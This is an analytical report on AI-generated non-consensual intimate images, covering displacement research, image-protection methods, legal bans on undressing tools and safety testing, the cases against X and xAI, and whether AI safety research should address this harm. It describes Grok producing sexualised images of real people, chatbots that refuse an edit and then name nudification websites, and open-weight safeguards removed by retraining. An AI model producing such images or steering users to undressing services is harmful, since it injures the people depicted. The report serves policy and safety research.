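Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied activity on three other forums after the closure. They compared each forum's section for AI-generated or requested images with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site that had closely matched the section's activity before the closure. They estimated the effect as the gap between the two afterwards. Activity rose above the control by 737 posts a week on one forum, 103 on another and about 3,300 on a board where people request such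 images.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the abuse moved instead of shrinking. The study is good evidence that the closure didn't reduce activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, and the method can't separate the effects of the two events. On the first forum, the rise began before either. Improvements in AI tools could also explain part of the gap, because they wouldn't affect sections devoted to ordinary pornography. The closed site had collected about 48,700 posts in seven years, or some 130 a week, so its former users would have had to post far more often to account for 737 extra posts on a single forum.

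### Protective changes to photographs

People can also try to make their photographs harder to edit. Protective software makes slight changes to the pixels, invisible to a person, that are meant to make an editing model's output garbled or unlike the subject. This needs no cooperation from whoever runs the model. BodyBench tests such changes, but a protected photograph's score means little without an unprotected photograph's score for comparison.

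An abuser can save a protected photograph and wait for a model that ignores the pattern, so the person posting it has to protect it against models that may not exist yet. The method also does nothing for pictures already online, or for those that a school or a friend posts.

An abuser needs only one usable photograph. Suppose that someone has 50 protected pictures online and the protection works on 95% of them, independently. The chance that it works on all 50 is

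0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

In practice the failures would tend to occur together, which raises that chance, but a high success rate per picture can still leave a person exposed. Protection would be more useful if social networks applied it automatically to every upload, because people wouldn't have to anticipate being targeted. Even so, it is best seen as a way to waste an abuser's time.

### Does it help to stop only casual abusers?

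A determined person can get round all of these measures. Old models still circulate, banned ones reappear elsewhere, and people who lack the skill can pay someone to do the work. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers of sexual AI work on the freelance site Fiverr, 87.6% of which broke the site's rules on pornography and deepfakes. On this view, filtering training data lowers a model's quality somewhat and prevents nothing.

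Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that most people aren't determined. Extra cost and inconvenience can put off someone acting on impulse, and many of those who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill. They mainly draw a parallel with digital piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The parallel is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no lawful substitute for a nude picture of a classmate, so some people will give up while others may search harder.

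The request board that Cui and colleagues studied offers more direct evidence. Over the 41 days, users posted 16,876 requests for sexual images of particular people, although free models and cheap websites were available to them. Many were evidently unable or unwilling to make the images themselves. Cui and colleagues matched only 22.6% of the requests to a reply showing the same person. That is probably an undercount, since the matching relied mostly on face recognition, but it suggests that many people did not get the images they requested.

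The same board shows how friction can fail. A few skilled users make pictures for the rest, and 61 of them, all posting under a name, produced about a fifth of the material. The effect on the total can be estimated with invented figures. Suppose that casual users make 70% of all attempts, and a new obstacle stops half of them but none of the determined users. Abuse falls by 35%. If everyone it stopped then posted a request, and 22.6% of them got their picture, the fall would be

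35% × (1 − 0.226) ≈ 27%.

That would still be a large reduction. It would be larger if the forum also removed its most active suppliers, who are few and easy to identify by their chosen names.

Some of the 28 creators whom Mink and colleagues interviewed began making sexual AI content because a chatbot's safety filter had made them curious. But interviews with people who persisted can't show how many others met the same filter and lost interest, and most of the interviewees said nothing about making pictures of real people. After X tightened Grok's rules, ISD counted more than 33,000 posts in February 2026 asking Grok to change a woman's appearance, and about 15,000 in March. We would expect such a fall if most users had been acting on a whim, though fading publicity may explain much of it and some users may have gone elsewhere.

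On balance, the friction argument is sound as long as nobody overstates the benefit. It justifies measures that barely inconvenience everyone else, such as removing nudification apps from stores or checking likeness models before publication. It is a weaker justification for measures that heavily burden legitimate users, because the benefit depends on how many abusers are casual, and nobody has measured that well.

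### Assistants that direct users elsewhere

If small obstacles deter abuse, a chatbot can do harm without making an image. It might refuse to undress someone in a photo but then, when the user asks what else to try, name a website that will. That saves the user the effort of searching, which may have been the main obstacle for a casual abuser.

A chatbot that searches the web may find articles recommending nudification tools and summarise them for the user. ISD found such articles near the top of the results on every search engine it examined. In an audit that Ding and colleagues cite, searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing for terms such as "undress app" each led to at least one nudification service within the first 20 results.

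It is much less clear how often chatbots do this. ISD's traffic figures have no separate category for chatbots, and probably include visits from links in chatbots' answers among referrals from other websites. Referrals made up 16.1% of visits to the ten largest sites. That sets a loose upper limit on visits from chatbot links, but it leaves out anyone who read a site's name in a chatbot's answer and typed it in.

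Independent researchers could easily measure whether chatbots direct users to services that undress people in images, because the test produces no images. They would ask a chatbot to undress an invented person and, after it refused, ask where else it could be done and record whether the answer named or linked to a working service. They should also ask what a worried parent or a victim might ask, such as how to report one of these websites or get a picture removed, because a chatbot that refused to discuss the subject at all would pass the first test without helping the people who most need an answer.

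Developers should find it easier to stop chatbots recommending nudification websites than to fix most of the problems with image editing, because the chatbot doesn't have to work out who is in a photograph or whether she agreed. They can keep a list of known services and block those names and links in the chatbot's answers and search results. They would need to update the list as sites move, and it would always be somewhat out of date.

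## What does the law require of image generators, and what does it let testers do?

Until 2026, most laws on AI-generated NCII punished people for making or sharing the pictures, or required platforms to take them down. They set few requirements for what the company behind an image generator had to prevent. Supplying a tool for making such pictures became a crime in the UK on 29 June 2026, and an EU ban followed on 2 December. Both laws make a company's safeguards legally important, but testing them can be illegal.

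### Offences for people who make or share images

Countries disagree about when the crime begins. In some, a person can legally make a sexualised picture of a colleague as long as nobody else sees it. In others, making it is enough, or even asking for it. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compared the offences that apply to pictures of adults. These are some of them:

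| | Conduct the law punishes | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Publishing, or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Australian federal law | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the picture |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing | 1 year |
| | Distributing | 2 years |
| Florida | Generating or requesting | 5 years |
| South Korea | Making | 7 years |
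| | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |

England and Wales have moved towards stricter rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create or request an intimate picture of another adult without that person's consent or a reasonable belief in it. The offence has applied since early 2026, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. Only magistrates' courts can try it, which limits the sentence. According to Bailie, the offence doesn't depend on motive, so it also covers pictures made as a joke. Northern Ireland has no equivalent yet, though its justice minister plans one.

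England's ban on requests fills a gap that forum users have noticed in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make this material, found users who understood that the Act applies to platforms and to people who share pictures, but not to those who request them, promote the tools or teach others to use them. In England, making a request appears to be an offence even if nobody supplies the image. Most requests on the board that Cui and colleagues studied had no matching reply, but a user in England could still be prosecuted for posting such a request.

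South Korea goes further still by banning people from saving or watching such material. The ban could reduce demand, but it might also apply to researchers who save examples to study them.

### Removal within 48 hours

The US and the UK both now require platforms to remove a reported picture within 48 hours. The US requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. *It Takes a Forum* warns that relying on a single agency risks selective enforcement.

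The British duty comes from the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and has applied since 29 June. It covers search engines as well as platforms where users post. The report must come from the person pictured or someone acting for them, who has to declare that it is true and made in good faith. The platform can refuse if it considers the picture not intimate or the person reporting it unconnected to the person pictured. In the Instagram case that the Oversight Board decided in 2026, Meta left a video up partly because the woman hadn't reported it herself. Under the British rule, a friend's report on her behalf would start the platform's deadline.

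The two laws also differ on copies. The US Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, while the British duty extends to anything the platform identifies as "substantially the same". The broader wording should cover a cropped or recoloured version, but probably not a new picture of the same woman in a different pose, which an image generator can produce in seconds. Removal is therefore better suited to copies of a single leaked photograph than to generated images, which can keep being replaced with new ones.

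The duty also depends on the victim finding the picture. The UK has tried to reduce that burden by providing for a register of reported images. JMW says the aim is for a single report to remove a picture from several platforms and block later uploads, but someone still has to find the picture first.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content but sets no fixed deadline for removal. Only the largest platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce wider risks.

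Removal duties have little effect on a chatbot that shows its images only to the person who requested them. DSIT, the UK's technology department, said ministers were legislating to bring chatbots such as Grok under the Online Safety Act. When the Crime and Policing Act became law in April, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) still described chatbots as "set to be" brought under the rules on illegal content.

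### Bans on tools, and what they ask of general-purpose generators

Under the Crime and Policing Act, making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "generator of purported intimate images" is an offence with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool to create such images. A nudification website would clearly meet this test, whatever its terms said about consent. A general-purpose image generator that sometimes fails to block such images probably wouldn't, though it would be more likely to if the company advertised undressing or knowingly let it become a main use of the product.

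A defendant who meets the test can still avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. A developer's main evidence would be its safeguards. It could show a court that it had measured how often they failed and fixed the worst weaknesses, but it would have little to show if it had never tested them.

The offence also covers some of the people whom refusals can't stop. The Act counts a program, electronic information and a service as "things", so the offence could cover an add-on file trained to undress people in images. A host that only stores such a file for a user is exempt while it doesn't know what the file is, but must remove it promptly once it does. That would put legal pressure on model hosts that ignore complaints. The offence doesn't cover using or possessing an undressing tool, though making a picture with one is a separate crime.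 Foreign owners are harder to prosecute, because the Act expressly extends the offence abroad only for UK nationals and UK organisations.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two practices to those the AI Act prohibits outright. From 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that creates or manipulates non-consensual intimate material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The other new prohibition concerns CSAM.

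According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban covers systems intended to produce this material. It also covers systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. So a general-purpose generator isn't banned merely because it occasionally produces such material.

After Grok, developers of photo editors cannot easily argue that undressing requests are unforeseeable. The meaning of "reproducible" is less clear. Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 82% of Reuters' first batch of requests, which would count as reproducible on any reading. OpenAI's Images 2.5 Sunburst let an unsafe sexual image through in about one of every 193 difficult tests. A failure that rare might not count if "reproducible" means that the same request keeps working. If it means that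 a persistent user can expect to succeed eventually, almost every generator would count, and the outcome would depend on whether its safeguards were adequate. Regulators and courts will have to choose between these readings, and a published failure rate would give them evidence to consider.

Euronews (2026) reported that the ban applies to developers outside the EU who offer their systems to people there. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Such a fine would matter a great deal to Google or xAI, but much less to an anonymous website that regulators can't find.

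### When a safety test is a crime

Both tool laws favour companies that know how well their safeguards work. But in many places, making CSAM is a crime whatever the purpose, so a developer who tests whether a model can produce it commits the offence if the model does. Writing as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) said companies were "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII, or faced significant legal risk if they did. He argued that developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

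On 12 November 2025 the British government proposed that ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run tests, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The announcement concerned images of children, but the amendments that Hanson put forward the same day also covered adult NCII. Parliament kept that wider scope, and the final list of offences for which ministers may create a defence includes creating, requesting and sharing intimate images of adults.

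The scheme isn't operating yet, as far as the public record shows. The power to set it up came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects no one until ministers make regulations and authorise particular testers. They don't appear to have made any regulations. British developers therefore have to take "all reasonable steps" against abuse without the defence that would let them test for some of it.

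The gap matters more for some tests than for others. The table is an inference from the wording of the offences in England and Wales, and it is not legal advice:

| Test | Main legal risk | Would the planned defence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised edits of adult volunteers who agreed | Low, because the creation offence requires a lack of consent | Hardly needed |
| Sexualised edits of strangers' photographs | Creating intimate pictures without consent | Yes |
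| Requests for CSAM | Making an indecent image of a child | Yes |
| Retraining a model to see whether it can be made to undress people | Making or adapting a banned tool | No |

The test with volunteers described earlier could therefore go ahead without the scheme, as long as the consent is specific and the researchers respect its limits. Tests involving CSAM can't rely on consent, because a child can't give it, so authorised access matters most there. A version of the test that stops before generating anything would also reduce the risk.

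The last row looks like an oversight, since developers need that test to check the safeguards in open-weight models. Ministers can create a testing defence for the offence of making a CSAM generator, but the list of offences this power covers omits the equivalent offence for adult images. Ministers can add it by regulation, without a new Act. Without such a defence, a developer that kept the retrained model secure could argue that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent abuse, but it would have to prove this in court.

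There is good reason to approve testers individually, because a general exemption for "research" would give abusers an obvious excuse. But the Act also lets ministers charge fees and attach conditions, with criminal fines for breaking them. Large developers can meet these demands more easily than a university group can. If the only authorised testers are companies checking their own products and a few charities, the scheme will improve safeguards but give the public little independent evidence about them.

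In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication, so testers don't break it by generating images of adults that they never publish. State law can be stricter: Florida prohibits generating an altered sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, so a tester there would need to use volunteers or invented people. Using either doesn't remove the legal barrier to testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

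### The cases against X and xAI

Grok's worst weeks of generating sexualised images came before the tool bans and removal deadlines applied, so the authorities pursuing X and xAI have mostly had to rely on broader laws. In early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. Fontana and colleagues report that the Commission cited the risk of manipulated sexual images, and possibly of child sexual abuse, from Grok's integration into X.

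The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce such risks, including risks of gender-based violence. The main issue is therefore what X did about a foreseeable danger, more than whether any single picture was legal. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still sexualising real people more than two months after the outcry began, which suggests a continuing weakness rather than a brief mistake.

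Canada's privacy commissioner has gone furthest, finding in June that X and xAI had not shown that their safeguards work. The suits that Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November are at an early stage. Virginia's complaint argues that the images harmed consumers. If the inconsistent results that Virginia's investigators got reflect how Grok behaves now, the new EU ban could also become relevant, because it applies to what a system does after 2 December.

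### Do these laws reduce the abuse?

In a 2024 experiment on X by Qiwei and colleagues, which Fontana and colleagues describe, reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright reports led to fast ones. This is the best reason to expect removal duties to have some effect, because platforms evidently can remove pictures quickly when they have a strong legal reason to. The 48-hour rules are meant to give them that reason for intimate images, and repeating the experiment now would show whether the rules have done so.

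Before creating these images became an offence, Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, said that police and prosecutors weren't effectively enforcing the existing ban on sharing them, and called conviction rates "woefully low". The ban on creation will be harder to enforce, because other people rarely find out about a picture that never leaves its maker's phone.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared three forums and found more activity after the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and a large deepfake site closed. Their data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to remove anything. The study therefore tests whether a new criminal offence and a well-publicised closure deterred people, but it can't test the effect of the removal duty. The researchers saw no sign that the forums were taking pictures down.

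They repeated the analysis on sections of each site that the law shouldn't have affected, to judge whether the increases could be chance. On one forum, the deepfake section departed from its predicted activity more than any of the other 26 sections, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. The request board had only nine comparison sections, so even the most extreme possible result would happen by chance one time in ten. The researchers counted that result as significant, which is generous, since the usual threshold is one in 20.

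The timing also leaves the cause of the increase unclear. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the assumed starting date on the first forum back to 16 March 2025, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the estimated increase barely changed (763 extra posts a week instead of 737), but the break from earlier activity became much sharper. Users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, or something unrelated may have driven the increase.

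On another of the forums, posts tagged "AI-generated" increased, those tagged "Fakes" hardly changed, and those tagged "Celebrities" fell by about 65 a week, though that fall could be due to chance. Some users may have just changed their tags. Still, the law's passage didn't cause an immediate collapse in activity.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a precedent for laws displacing online activity to other countries. After the US passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, two large sites for sex advertising stopped operating. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased at foreign sites outside US jurisdiction. Nudification websites can move just as easily, which is one argument for also placing duties on the app stores, payment firms and hosting companies they depend on.

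A more recent study has produced a striking figure. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, reported in October that one in six women in the European Parliament were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Between 26 and 30 September they searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 websites known for deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women. They found 50 members, of whom 46 were women, and sorted the results into five categories:

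| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual picture, still online | 8 |
| A page linking an AI undressing tool beside the member's biography or portrait | 22 |
| An active page under the member's name, source material or a forum request | 11 |
| A search result whose content had gone, or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a website that had been taken down | 26 |

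A member can appear in several rows. The eight with a picture still online were all women, about one in 35 of the women in the Parliament. The "one in six" includes women whose portrait appeared next to a link to an undressing tool, even if nobody had used it, and others for whom only an old search result remained. The first three rows cover at most 41 people, so at least nine of the 50 were counted only because of search results that no longer led to any content.

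The other categories can still cause harm. A page that puts a politician's portrait beside an undressing tool encourages people to use the tool on her, and a search result linking her name to pornography can damage her even after the page is gone. The search could also miss a lot, because it covered only 200 websites and depended on Google having indexed a page under the member's name. It would not have found pictures shared in private chats.

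Shultz and colleagues conclude that the EU's rules "are not stopping" the harm, which is true in that the harm continues. But a single count can't show whether those rules have reduced it. It also can't show the effect of the ban on tools, which began two months after the search. The count is still a useful baseline, especially the eight members with live pictures and the 22 with pages advertising undressing tools. If researchers repeat the search in a year with the same websites and categories, finding these advertising pages in fewer than 22 members would be some evidence that the ban is working, provided the pages haven't just moved to websites outside the original 200.

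## Should AI safety research take on this harm, and how?

AI safety researchers study how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, and the safety policies of leading AI companies concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of human control. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Qiwei and colleagues argue that the field should also treat AI-generated NCII as a core concern. They support their argument with a review of research on defences against deepfakes.

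### What the ICML review found

The review began with a Google Scholar search for papers published between 2020 and 2025. A paper had to match one term about defence ("detection", "detector", "forensics", "recognition" or "watermark") and one about the subject ("deepfake", "synthetic image", "fake image" or "diffusion"). Qiwei and colleagues then narrowed the results:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
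| Search Google Scholar | 965 |
| Keep papers from six leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, preprints, and papers from elsewhere with more than 80 citations | 379 |
| Keep the most cited | 100 |
| Remove irrelevant papers, such as those on finding tumours or cracks in steel, and one retracted paper | 39 |

They read the remaining 39 papers for any discussion of NCII, looking for terms such as "revenge porn", "nudity" and "undress". Thirty-four never mentioned it. Five mentioned it in passing, for example in the introduction, and none included a defence designed for it.

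The search terms probably explain part of this result. Papers on detection and watermarking are about whether a picture is real, so they discuss the people who might be fooled. The search was poorly suited to finding work on stopping a model from making the picture at all. Qiwei and colleagues cite some of this work themselves, including a method for erasing concepts from a trained model and Anti-DreamBooth, which alters a person's photographs so that a model can't easily learn their face. Both appeared in 2023 at a conference on the review's list. Much of the research on nudification websites has appeared at computer security conferences, and the review included papers from those conferences only if they had more than 80 citations.

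The reviewers also cut the list to 100 papers before removing irrelevant ones. They then discarded 61 of the 100 as irrelevant, without ever examining the other 279. Ranking by citations favours older papers, some of which predate the image generators that made this abuse easy. Google Scholar shows no more than about 1,000 results for any search, so the 965 may have been the top of a longer list.

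The review is therefore good evidence that the best-known research on detecting deepfakes ignores sexual abuse, but it can't show that AI research as a whole does. Someone could check the broader claim in a few weeks by adding search terms such as "unlearning" and "image protection", including the security conferences, and removing irrelevant papers before ranking the rest.

### Is sexual abuse most of what people do with generative AI?

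Qiwei and colleagues also write that NCII probably accounts for "more than half of generative AI usage", which is almost certainly wrong. As evidence, they cite Bouchaud's sample of Grok images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok, and a 2023 report by the company Security Hero, which put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at up to 98%.

The two Grok figures cover one product at the height of a scandal, and neither shows who had consented. Security Hero's figure describes deepfake videos, a tiny part of what people make with generative AI. None of the three can support a claim about generative AI in general.

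Even a rough comparison shows that the claim is far off. The Center's estimate works out at about 1.9 million sexualised images a week. Even if all of them were NCII, they would equal about 0.05% of the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI says people create with its models.

The claim doesn't hold for Grok on X after the January restrictions, either. Only 2.5% of the public conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected produced an image, and their confirmed NCII cases made up about one in 1,300 of the total.

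The number of people this harm may affect is a better reason to study it than the share of images it makes up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. People who never found out about such an image couldn't report it, and others may have been mistaken. But if the true figure is near 2%, this is already one of the most common ways AI seriously harms people.

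### What frontier safety frameworks cover

Large AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will decide whether a powerful new model is safe enough to release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks commonly define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger safeguards. They also commonly include a commitment to stop deployment under certain conditions.

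OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To apply it to ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI asked the model to draw its answers to biology and hacking questions, including a visible "scratchpad" of reasoning. It then graded the final answer in each picture. Neither version of the model reached the "High" threshold in either subject, but OpenAI still checked every input and output against a special policy on biological risk as a precaution.

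Earlier in the same system card, OpenAI warns that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones of real people. The Preparedness Framework has no category for that risk. OpenAI has safeguards against it but doesn't set a level of risk at which it would delay a release.

Sexual abuse is missing partly because of how OpenAI chooses what to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. AI-generated NCII is plausible and measurable, and victims often can't undo it. Its novelty is debatable, since people faked nude photographs long before AI. It fails on severity, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars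 in economic damage.

The thresholds are lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The risks it addresses include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. Spread over Grok's three million sexualised images, $1 billion is about $333 an image, and the harm to many of the victims was surely worse than losing $333. But humiliation and fear wouldn't count towards the total, however many people suffered them, because they aren't property damage.

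Other developers have chosen similar categories. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The version of xAI's framework dated 31 December 2025, the day Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini, had two main categories, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). The version that took effect on 30 June 2026, after months of investigations into Grok's images, names four primary risk domains: CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation (xAI, 2026). The company says it may assess other risks and acknowledges that severe harms can affect fundamental rights, so it could add sexual abuse without rewriting the document.

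Adding a category wouldn't help much on its own. A capability threshold is useful when nobody yet knows whether a model can do something dangerous, but image generators passed the relevant threshold for NCII years ago. Their safeguards now vary in how well they work. It would be more useful to set a release condition, such as not launching a photo editor until its failure rate on sexual edits of real people is below a published limit.

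OpenAI says the best way to address manipulation may be to monitor a model after release instead of testing its capabilities beforehand. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it also handles persuasion outside that framework, through product rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI could treat sexual abuse the same way, as long as it published the results.

Public bodies have taken a broader view than companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses NCII alongside fraud and blackmail as a criminal use of AI. It points out that some content does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic, which is also Qiwei and colleagues' main argument. It also describes filtering sexual content out of training data as an emerging and effective method. That is more optimistic than Creţu and colleagues' experiments with glasses justify, at least when users can retrain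 the model.

Government AI safety institutes have done some work in this area, with more emphasis on children. When the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced a criminal misuse team whose work would include research on AI-generated child abuse images. In the US, NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, published a review in November 2024 of technical ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, including CSAM and intimate images of real adults.

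The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for warning about catastrophic risks, also considers current harms when it grades companies. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The overall grade combines six domains, so the fall is not a judgement on Grok's images alone.

### Reasons for leaving the subject to others

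Some people object that safety research should concentrate on catastrophes. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control could kill millions of people, and there may be no chance to learn from the first failure. Police, charities, regulators and platform moderators already work on sexual abuse, but very few people know how to study a model that deceives its developers. If one of those few researchers moves to image safeguards, the loss could be much greater than the gain.

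That is a good argument against moving a specialist in deceptive models to this subject, but not against anyone working on it. Most of the work described below suits people who already study image models, misuse or open-weight safeguards, and few of them would otherwise be working on loss of control. The argument is stronger for funding, because money spent on this subject can't be spent on anything else. A funder who cares only about preventing extinction will reasonably spend it elsewhere. But a field that says it protects people from AI needs a better reason than that to ignore a harm that is already happening.

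A second objection is that the law and trust-and-safety teams, the company staff who enforce rules on misuse, should handle this harm. Qiwei and colleagues reply that laws take years while the technology changes in weeks. They say that abusers had moved from face-swapping to diffusion models by the time the UK passed its Online Safety Act. This example is weaker than it sounds, because a law that bans a kind of picture applies no matter what software made it.

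The laws themselves provide a stronger reply. Britain allows a defence of "all reasonable steps", and an Arkansas law of April 2025 is similar. According to Kamachee and colleagues, it lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if it lacked reasonable safeguards. A court can't judge what is reasonable unless somebody has measured what safeguards can achieve. Researchers also share responsibility for deepfake tools. A 2025 study cited by Qiwei and colleagues found that software shared on a large deepfake forum referred to 43 academic papers.

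Trust-and-safety teams know far more about real misuse than outsiders do, but they work for the company whose product is causing it. At X, these teams repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Former employees told the newspaper that xAI had ignored internal warnings and loosened its limits on sexual material. Independent researchers could have published a failure rate for the tools, although they couldn't have overruled those managers.

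Technical prevention makes abuse harder and so stops some casual abusers, even though determined people will get round it. Critics who call it futile for that reason are right to warn about false hope, because a person who trusts a protective filter may post pictures that she would otherwise have kept private. Anyone who offers such a tool to the public should explain which models it fails against and expect that list to grow.

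The last objection, a practical one, is that researchers may struggle to get funding or support from their universities, and reviewers may be uncomfortable with sexual subjects. Kamachee and colleagues likewise blame the shortage of open research on taboos and on ethical and legal barriers. Qiwei and colleagues answer that algorithmic fairness was a fringe topic a decade ago, and that a few influential papers and two dedicated conferences, both founded in 2018, made it respectable.

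The comparison with fairness is encouraging but incomplete, because researchers could test a face recognition system for bias without risking a criminal charge, while testing an image generator for sexual abuse sometimes carries that risk. Still, the taboo is not absolute. ICML accepted Qiwei and colleagues' paper, and the US National Science Foundation supported it. Fontana and colleagues had money from the Dutch Research Council and an unrestricted gift from Google. Projects that never found a funder leave no such record, so these successes don't show how often that happens.

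### What safety researchers could learn from it

Work on this harm could also help people who care mainly about catastrophic risks. Safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon are hard to evaluate in real use because genuine attempts are rare and successful ones may not exist. Attempts to make sexualised images of real people are common, and Fontana and colleagues found enough safeguard failures on one platform to study which requests get through, who repeats them and how the pattern changes over time.

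Image misuse and more dangerous AI abilities raise several of the same questions. Developers want to know whether two checks miss the same requests, whether someone can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, and whether users who are refused give up or try another service. For open-weight models, another question is how much retraining it takes to remove a safeguard. Researchers can study these questions in image misuse now, then check whether the answers apply to more dangerous abilities.

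Some findings about sexualised images won't carry over to risks such as chemical weapons. Whether a sexual edit is abusive depends on consent, which the model can't verify, while instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Most people who use a chatbot to undress a classmate in a photo have little skill or patience, so a safeguard that stops them might not delay a trained chemist for long. Researchers will probably learn more about monitoring, persistence and displacement than about the most capable attackers.

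The clearest lesson may be about how companies decide what to release. In its June framework, xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The Washington Post's account suggests that managers at the same group of companies disregarded their own safety staff when the danger was sexual abuse. It would be unwise to assume that they would behave differently if the danger were a pandemic, though they might. Safety researchers who assess frameworks should ask who can stop a release, and what happened the last time that person tried to stop one.

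Safety research should therefore take on part of this problem, especially measuring safeguards and making open-weight models harder to misuse. Legal help, counselling and most removal work should stay with the people who already do them.

### A research agenda

Safety research could sensibly start with a threat model centred on the person in the picture, describing who the attacker is, what they have and what counts as success. Qiwei and colleagues recommend learning from computer security research on abusive relationships, which had to drop the assumption that attackers are strangers. An ex-partner may have hundreds of private photographs, so a useful defence might stop a model from learning the victim's face. A stranger may have one profile picture, in which case the defence might stop the model from changing her clothes.

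Security researchers could write these threat models with victim support organisations for little money. The main obstacle is limited evidence about the people responsible, only three of whom appear in Mink and colleagues' interviews. Researchers shouldn't assume that all victims want the same outcome. A tool that deletes images automatically would suit someone who wants every copy deleted immediately, but it could destroy evidence that someone else may need for a prosecution.

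Developers should then report a failure rate for sexualised images of real people. OpenAI could do this soonest, since its tests already include compromising depictions of real people and it would mainly need to report the sexual ones separately. Its competitors could adopt the same format. But the first company to publish would invite criticism that companies that don't publish avoid. Kamachee and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing problem with transparency in general. Companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to publish on the same day, or a regulator could require all of them to report the figure.

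Shared proxy tests would make those figures easier to compare. A university group could design them, and a government institute could keep part of the test hidden so that developers couldn't train for it. Nobody yet knows how well a harmless proxy test predicts failures on sexual images. Researchers could check by running a proxy test and a test with consenting volunteers on several systems, then seeing whether both rank the systems in the same order. The rankings would match by chance one time in six with three systems and one time in 120 with five, so five would be a reasonable minimum. The tests need cooperation from developers, and some need legal permission that British ministers haven't yet granted.

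Qiwei and colleagues also call for methods that don't depend on an operator's goodwill, and these deserve more of the technical effort. Academic groups could develop safeguards that survive retraining, and companies that release open weights could attack their own models before release. Conferences could ask authors how much retraining their defence withstood. Commercial pressure is a serious obstacle because developers pay for safeguards that benefit people who aren't their customers. Developers also remember that many users abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.

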